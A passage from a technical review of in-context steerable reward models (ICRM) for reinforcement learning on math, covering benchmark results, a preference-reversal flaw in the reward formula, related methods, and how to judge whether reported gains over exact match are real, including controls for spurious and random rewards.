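| ICRM | 8 | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| ICRM | 32 | 69.8 | 91.1 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

With 64 demonstrations, ICRM's average reached 70.8, but its math accuracy was only 62.1. The Skywork model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preference data, gets the same math score without demonstrations. ICRM has half as many parameters, so matching that score is respectable, but the demonstrations did not make it more accurate on math than the Skywork model. Almost two thirds of the gain in ICRM's average between 1 and 32 demonstrations comes from chat.

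A likely reason is that demonstrations can point the model to a distinction it already detects but can't teach it to detect a new one. A refusal of a harmful request is easy to recognise from the text, so the demonstrations only have to indicate which behaviour to prefer. To prefer a correct solution over an incorrect one, the model also has to find the mistake, and eight solutions to other problems help little with that.

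Hong and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to two ordinary reward models without retraining them, the Skywork model and another called GRM. Their RM-Bench averages got worse:

| Demonstrations | Skywork | GRM | ICRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2 | 68.2 | – |
| 1 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| 8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| 64 | 67.8 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

A developer therefore can't just paste examples into a published reward model and expect it to improve. Training with demonstrations makes a model responsive to them, but even with eight demonstrations, the number used in the reasoning experiment, ICRM still scored 2.6 points lower than the Skywork model did without any.

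Hong and colleagues tried penalties of λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. As the theory predicts, smaller penalties led to higher preference probabilities and larger values of τ in training. On SafeRLHF, τ also rose with the number of demonstrations, and its range was widest at λ = 0.1, the setting they used for the benchmarks. The rise with more demonstrations is weak evidence that the model detects useful information in them, since the loss rewards it for tracking their number.

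### Training a policy on the steered score

For the reasoning experiment, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base using GRPO, with 64 problems per batch, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The eight math demonstrations given to ICRM were unrelated to the training problems, so they could not reveal an answer. The comparison policies learned from rewards based on either the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model or exact-match checks with the Math-Verify library.

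The learned score's correlation with exact match was 0.691 for ICRM with λ = 0.1, 0.685 for ICRM with λ = 0.5, and 0.663 for the Skywork model. By squared correlation, ICRM with λ = 0.1 accounts for 48 percent of the variation in exact match and the Skywork model for 44 percent, so ICRM's advantage is small.

The correlation is also not quite the right measurement for GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each problem before it updates the policy. Hong and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the eight responses to each problem against their average reward. A score could correlate well with accuracy by being higher on easy problems, even if it ordered the responses within each problem at random. Measuring how often an accepted rollout outscores a rejected one for the same prompt would avoid this.

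The table shows the policies' accuracy on MATH-500. The last column comes from a February 2026 version of the paper, which used an older policy model.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.4 | 45.0 |
| Skywork Bradley-Terry model | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| ICRM, better setting | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| ICRM, other setting | 50.2 | – |

ICRM solved 17 more of the 500 problems than exact match in its better setting and one fewer in the other. Chance may explain part of the 3.4-point gain, which is smaller than the 3.6-point difference between the two settings. A developer who had picked the other setting would have concluded that ICRM doesn't help. With the older policy, ICRM solved two more problems than exact match, a gain of 0.4 points.

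The comparison with the Skywork model does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations either, because ICRM started from Qwen3-4B-Base and the Skywork model from Llama 3.1, and the two also had different losses and input formats. Qwen3 may simply be better at math. A more informative control would train Qwen3-4B-Base with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the same inputs, including the demonstrations. Another would keep ICRM but replace the math demonstrations with chat ones. If the policy still reached about 53.8, the gain would not depend on demonstrating correctness.

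If the demonstrations worked perfectly, ICRM would give every correct response a utility 4.39 above every incorrect one. The utilities would then only repeat the correctness verdicts, as would the scores of an ideal model trained on correctness pairs. To beat a sound answer check, ICRM has to differ from this ideal in a useful way, for instance by giving low scores to "12 ÷ 4 = 3". It could also gain by recognising correct answers that Math-Verify rejects.

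### How confidence can reverse a preference

GRPO needs one number for each response, while ICRM's loss applies to pairs. Hong and colleagues used the product

reward = softplus(s) × u

as a heuristic. They reason that u gives the direction of the preference and softplus(s) the strength of the evidence for it.

The loss depends only on the difference between utilities, so, like other Bradley-Terry scores, they can include an arbitrary constant c for each prompt. GRPO normally removes this constant by subtracting the group's mean. But multiplying the utilities by softplus(s) first turns c into c × softplus(s), which varies between responses, so subtracting the mean no longer removes it.

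If ICRM has reached the exact optimum for eight demonstrations and λ = 0.1, then the correct solution to the apples problem and the solution that leaves Jane out have utilities that differ by 4.39 and softplus values that add up to 81. The loss for this pair doesn't determine how the 81 is divided, so the correct solution could have 30 and the wrong one 51.

| Constant c | Utility, correct | Utility, wrong | Product, correct | Product, wrong |
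|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.39 | 0 | 132 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.39 | 5 | 282 | 255 |
| 10 | 14.39 | 10 | 432 | 510 |

All three rows have the same loss and preference probability (0.988) for the correct solution. But when c exceeds about 6.3, the wrong solution gets the higher reward, and GRPO would train the policy towards it.

Writing w for softplus(s) shows where the reversal comes from. For any two responses A and B,

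w_A · u_A − w_B · u_B = (average w) · (u_A − u_B) + (average u) · (w_A − w_B)

The first term is the learned preference multiplied by a positive number. The second term depends on the average utility, which the loss does not determine. The second term is zero only if the two responses have equal confidence or their utilities average zero.

When every rollout in a group has the same confidence, multiplying by it has no effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any factor shared by the whole group. Any confidence that comes from the demonstrations themselves is shared in this way, because all the rollouts follow the same demonstrations. Only differences in confidence between rollouts can affect the policy, and ICRM's loss gives little reason to expect those differences to be meaningful.

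The reported results don't show how often reversals happened in training. Reversals require both a large constant and unequal confidence, and the policy with the better setting clearly learned something useful. The simplest precaution is to use the utility alone as the reward. A developer who wants to keep the confidence can subtract the group's mean utility before multiplying. In the example, the products would then be 66 and −112 regardless of the constant. This guarantees that a response with above-average utility gets a higher reward than one with below-average utility, though confidence could still reorder two responses on the same side of the average. Repeating the math experiment with utility alone would show whether the confidence output helps.

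### Other uses of a few examples

Carefully chosen examples can help an ordinary reward model, even though random ones usually don't. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) left the Skywork model's weights unchanged and trained a smaller model, called a retriever, to select labelled examples to put in the input. They tested it on safety and helpfulness preferences in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, languages that most reward models handle poorly. Averaged over three datasets and the four languages, the Skywork model was right 52.4 percent of the time with no examples, 51.5 percent with random ones, 55.2 percent with the most similar ones and 65.4 percent with those the retriever selected.

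To train the retriever, Ghosal and colleagues took a response already labelled good or bad and tried many pairs of good and bad examples in the reward model's input. They then trained the retriever to favour the pair that most raised the score of a good response or most lowered the score of a bad one. The retriever may therefore have learned to recognise good responses itself, which would explain part of the gain.

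The method would also need changing before use with GRPO. The retriever selects examples separately for each response, so two rollouts for the same problem could be scored with different examples. Those examples are part of the reward model's prompt, and each set could add a different arbitrary constant to the reward. ICRM avoids this problem when all rollouts share the same demonstrations.

Demonstrations also don't show how strong a preference is. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a simplified transformer that predicts a new person's choices from that person's earlier ones. If the two possible choices are labeled +1 and −1, and the true score gap between the responses is g, the average label is tanh(g/2). Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises it only from 0.964 to 0.999, so choices alone barely distinguish a strong preference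 from a very strong one. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that their model can't predict some people's choice probabilities correctly even with unlimited examples.

In their theory, adding the time each person took to choose solves the problem, because people decide faster when the gap is large. Under their model of decision-making, the average label divided by the average response time equals 2g. In an experiment on food choices, with 16 demonstrations from people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 percent. The proof covers one layer of a simplified form of attention, so it does not establish a limit for ICRM. A model can also get the probabilities wrong and still rank responses correctly. The remedy does not carry over directly to math, because an exact-match check has no response time to indicate how much better one solution is than another.

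Some papers use "few-shot" to describe small training sets. In *GFRIEND* (2025), Zhao, Bai and Zhao trained a generative reward model on 3,000 preference pairs. The model generates several judgements of each pair, and training contrasts those that reach the labelled choice with those that don't, giving more weight to contrasts between high-confidence judgements. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model scored 82.3 percent, compared with 57.0 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same number of pairs. However, that baseline seems to have been faulty, since it scored 46.7 and 44.2 percent on two other tests where random guessing would score 50 percent. Changing the model's preferences would require more training, so the method reduces the data needed to train a reward model but doesn't make the model steerable.

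A developer can also put the examples in the prompt of the model that solves the problems. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) added pairs of better and worse reasoning to the prompts of seven language models, without training any of them. With at most 1,600 tokens of reasoning, all seven scored higher on AIME 2024 than with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 32.0 to 38.9 percent, but reached only 30.2 percent when the prompt contained just the better reasoning. Five of the seven models scored higher with the pairs than with the better reasoning alone. The test is small, so these differences are rough. Still, a developer who already has eight good demonstrations can try them in the policy's prompt before building a reward model that uses them.

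## Judging a reported gain over exact match

Hong and colleagues trained one policy with their steered reward model, ICRM, and another with exact match. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the ICRM policy scored 53.8 percent and the exact-match policy scored 50.4 percent. The 17-problem gain could come from a better reward, chance, or some other difference between the two runs. Many papers that compare rewards report gains of about this size, so the same checks apply to them.

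### How much of the gain could be chance

The 500 problems are a sample of the many that could have been on the test. An accuracy p measured on n problems has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar problems. It is about 2.2 points for each policy and, if their errors are independent, √(2.23² + 2.24²), or about 3.2 points, for the difference between them. The gain of 3.4 points is therefore about one standard error, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 9.6. Two equally good rewards would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 28 percent of the time.

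This calculation is too pessimistic, because both policies answered the same problems. A paired comparison ignores the problems that both solved or both missed. If exactly one policy solved d of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about √d / 500. ICRM's net lead is 17 problems whatever d is, but the strength of the evidence depends on d:

| Problems only one policy solved | ICRM only | Exact match only | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors |
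|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 39 | 22 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 59 | 42 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 201 | 109 | 92 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The gain passes the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if d is about 75 or less. That would be low if the policies sampled their answers. For example, if a policy solves half of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, two runs of that same policy would differ in correctness on about 90 of the 500 problems.

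Sampling several answers per problem and averaging their scores reduces this source of noise. For two policies like the one in the example, this noise contributes 1.9 points to the standard error of the difference with one answer per problem, and 0.5 with 16. Sampling more answers doesn't reduce the error from having few problems or from an unusually lucky training run.

To measure luck in training, a developer has to repeat the whole run with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the prompts. The spread between seeds varies a lot between setups. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds each and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 for 32-billion ones. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on counting problems and found standard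 deviations from 0.5 to 3.9 points, depending on the training prompts. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If it is 3.9 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.5, which is larger than ICRM's gain.

Hong and colleagues repeated their reward-model benchmarks four times and reported the spread. For the trained policies, they report one accuracy per reward, without error bars, training seeds, problem-by-problem results, decoding settings or the number of answers per problem. Readers can therefore make only an unpaired comparison, and its result is compatible with no gain.

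### Other differences that could produce the gain

Hong and colleagues trained policies with two settings of ICRM's penalty, which gave them two chances to beat exact match. The settings scored 53.8 and 50.2, and they based their main claim on the first. They say they chose that setting because its scores correlated best with correctness before training, but the two correlations were almost equal, and a more flexible fit slightly favoured the other setting. The chosen setting had also done best in their steering tests, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. Still, if the two settings were equally good and their errors independent, the better score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. The mean of the two is 52.0, only 1.6 points above exact match. Choosing settings on separate validation problems and giving exact match as many tries would fix this.

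The choice of checkpoint can have the same effect. Hong and colleagues write that ICRM reached "up to" 53.8 percent and exact match "at most" 50.4, which may mean that each figure is the best of several checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score inflates every result and favours whichever run fluctuates more.

The comparison with the Skywork reward model is also confounded by differences in size and base model. A Bradley-Terry version of ICRM would remove these differences. Hong and colleagues built one for their steering tests, but they don't report how a policy trained with it performs on reasoning, which would have taken one more policy run to measure.

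The biggest concern is the low exact-match baseline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports 69.6 percent on MATH-500 after training the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with correctness rewards. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports 68.3 ± 2.3 percent. Both results are about 18 points above Hong and colleagues' exact-match policy and about 15 points above their best ICRM policy.

Some of that gap probably comes from the training data. Both papers used the MATH training problems, which closely resemble the test, while Hong and colleagues used a different math dataset. Prompts and limits on response length matter too. Hong and colleagues' exact-match run may also have been too short, and they don't say how many steps it took. A learned score gives GRPO a gradient even from groups where exact match gives every response the same verdict, so it could raise accuracy faster at first and have no advantage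 once exact match levels off. Faster learning would still be useful, but learning curves that continue until both runs level off would show whether the learned score also leads to higher final accuracy.

Weak baselines are a wider problem in this field. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues (2025) re-checked seven papers that claimed reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. The papers had substantially underreported how well the models did before training, and Chandak and colleagues did not find the claimed improvements.

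### Random rewards can raise scores too

Even a large gain over the untrained model doesn't show that the reward was informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps of GRPO with each of five rewards. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
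| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Anything inside an answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. A developer who tested a worthless reward model on this policy could have concluded that the reward model was nearly as good as exact match. On Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, the random and wrong-answer rewards did little or lowered accuracy. The correct-answer reward also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. On that test, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

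Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a behavior the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It solved 60.9 percent of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0 percent of the others. Training with the random reward raised the share of solutions with code to over 95 percent. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

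A coin-flip reward can strengthen a habit even though it pushes each token up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO also uses and which stops pushing a token further once its probability has moved by 20 percent. A token that starts at 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because no probability exceeds 1, so the rule never blocks its upward pushes, but it does block downward pushes below 0.72. On average the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones, and the policy becomes more confident in what it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved steadily but rose or fell depending on the random seed. In their February 2026 revision, they make clipping the main explanation and conclude that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

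Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again found none on Llama. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

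Memorisation may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help even without contaminated data, and that making a model more confident is not enough to improve it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and the prompt, with the same pattern in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the dispute as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

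In Chaudhry's experiment, a random-reward control lowered accuracy from 67.3 to 47.7 percent, while the correctness reward raised it to 78.7 percent. Each control was a single run. The counting problems were newly generated, so the model couldn't have memorised them, and the policy was updated only once per batch, so clipping had no effect. The result is therefore consistent with both the memorisation and the clipping explanations.

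Part of the original effect may also come from a low starting score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3 percent on MATH-500, using settings tuned for each model. That is 15 points above Shao and colleagues' figure for the untrained model and 6.5 points below their score after training with a random reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a prompt, considerably lowers the base models' scores. A policy trained with an unsuitable template can gain many points just by adapting to it.

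In the experiment behind the 53.8 percent result, exact match raised the policy's accuracy by 13.2 points and ICRM raised it by 16.6. There was no random-reward run, so we can't tell how many of those points any reward would have produced. Every policy in the two versions of the paper is a Qwen model, and testing a second model family would show whether the ranking of the rewards depends on behaviors that Qwen models already have. Shao and colleagues found this kind of dependence in two published methods, which worked consistently on Qwen models but seldom on others.

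### Gains that disappeared on re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested many published reasoning models under the same conditions. Reinforcement learning had reportedly raised the scores of three Open-RS models by 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the re-test, these models scored 28.9 to 31.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 percent for the model they were trained from. That starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across evaluation seeds. Of the models trained from it, only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

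Reinforcement learning did help base models. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 percent on MATH-500 to between 76.5 and 79.4 percent, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9 percent. The re-test casts more doubt on small differences between methods than on the training itself.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for a test as small as AIME 2024, where one extra solution adds 3.3 points. MATH-500 scores vary less between evaluation seeds, with a standard deviation below 2 points for most models. The same model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and Chaudhry saw changes of up to 2.3 points on 300 problems after moving to another machine. A developer should therefore evaluate every policy in a comparison on the same hardware and software.

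Even a precisely measured gain is of limited use if the benchmark is unsuitable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that training on benchmarks' training sets produced nearly the same scores as training directly on their test sets, which makes it hard to tell good methods apart on those benchmarks. The trained models also still struggled when the type or difficulty of the problems changed.

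### A minimal fair test

Four rewards are enough to test whether a learned score adds anything to exact match:

| Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Repaired exact-match check | Baseline |
| The same check plus the learned score | The reward being tested |
| The same sum, with scores shuffled among rollouts that share a verdict | Detects gains from varied rewards that carry no information |
| Coin flip | Detects gains that any reward would produce |

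The shuffled run is the most informative control. It keeps the exact-match verdicts and the spread of the scores but removes information about which correct response is better. If it does as well as the unshuffled run, the learned ranking wasn't helping. A developer who wants to replace the exact-match check can test the learned score alone and, as a control, shuffle it among all the rollouts for a prompt.

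All runs should use the same prompts and the same total compute, including the compute for scoring. Exact match takes less compute to score, so it should get extra rollouts. Each reward should get the same number of tuning trials on validation problems, and training should continue until validation accuracy levels off. The repaired check should combine a parser-based rule with a verifier that rejects junk answers.

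The test needs many more than 500 problems. If two policies differ on a fifth of the problems, a paired comparison needs about 1,400 problems for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points, even before allowing for variation between training seeds. The full MATH test set has 5,000. The developer should add hard problems written after the base model's release, and a set whose answers are hard to verify. A language model will have to grade some of those answers. It should be unrelated to the reward model and to the models that labelled the reward model's training pairs, and its input should not identify which policy wrote each answer.

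Each reward needs at least three training seeds on each of two model families, which makes 24 runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.8 points from variation between training runs alone. If the standard deviation were 3.9 points, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the developer would need more seeds.

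The developer should also decide before training what will count as a gain. Chaudhry counted a difference only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between seeds and went in the same direction on a harder test set. One comparison of training prompts produced a gain of 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 7.9, but failed this rule because one group's three runs varied too widely, from 70.0 to 77.7 percent. The study's 23 final runs and 27 tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model took about 253 GPU-hours in total. They trained only small add-on weights, so full training would take more.
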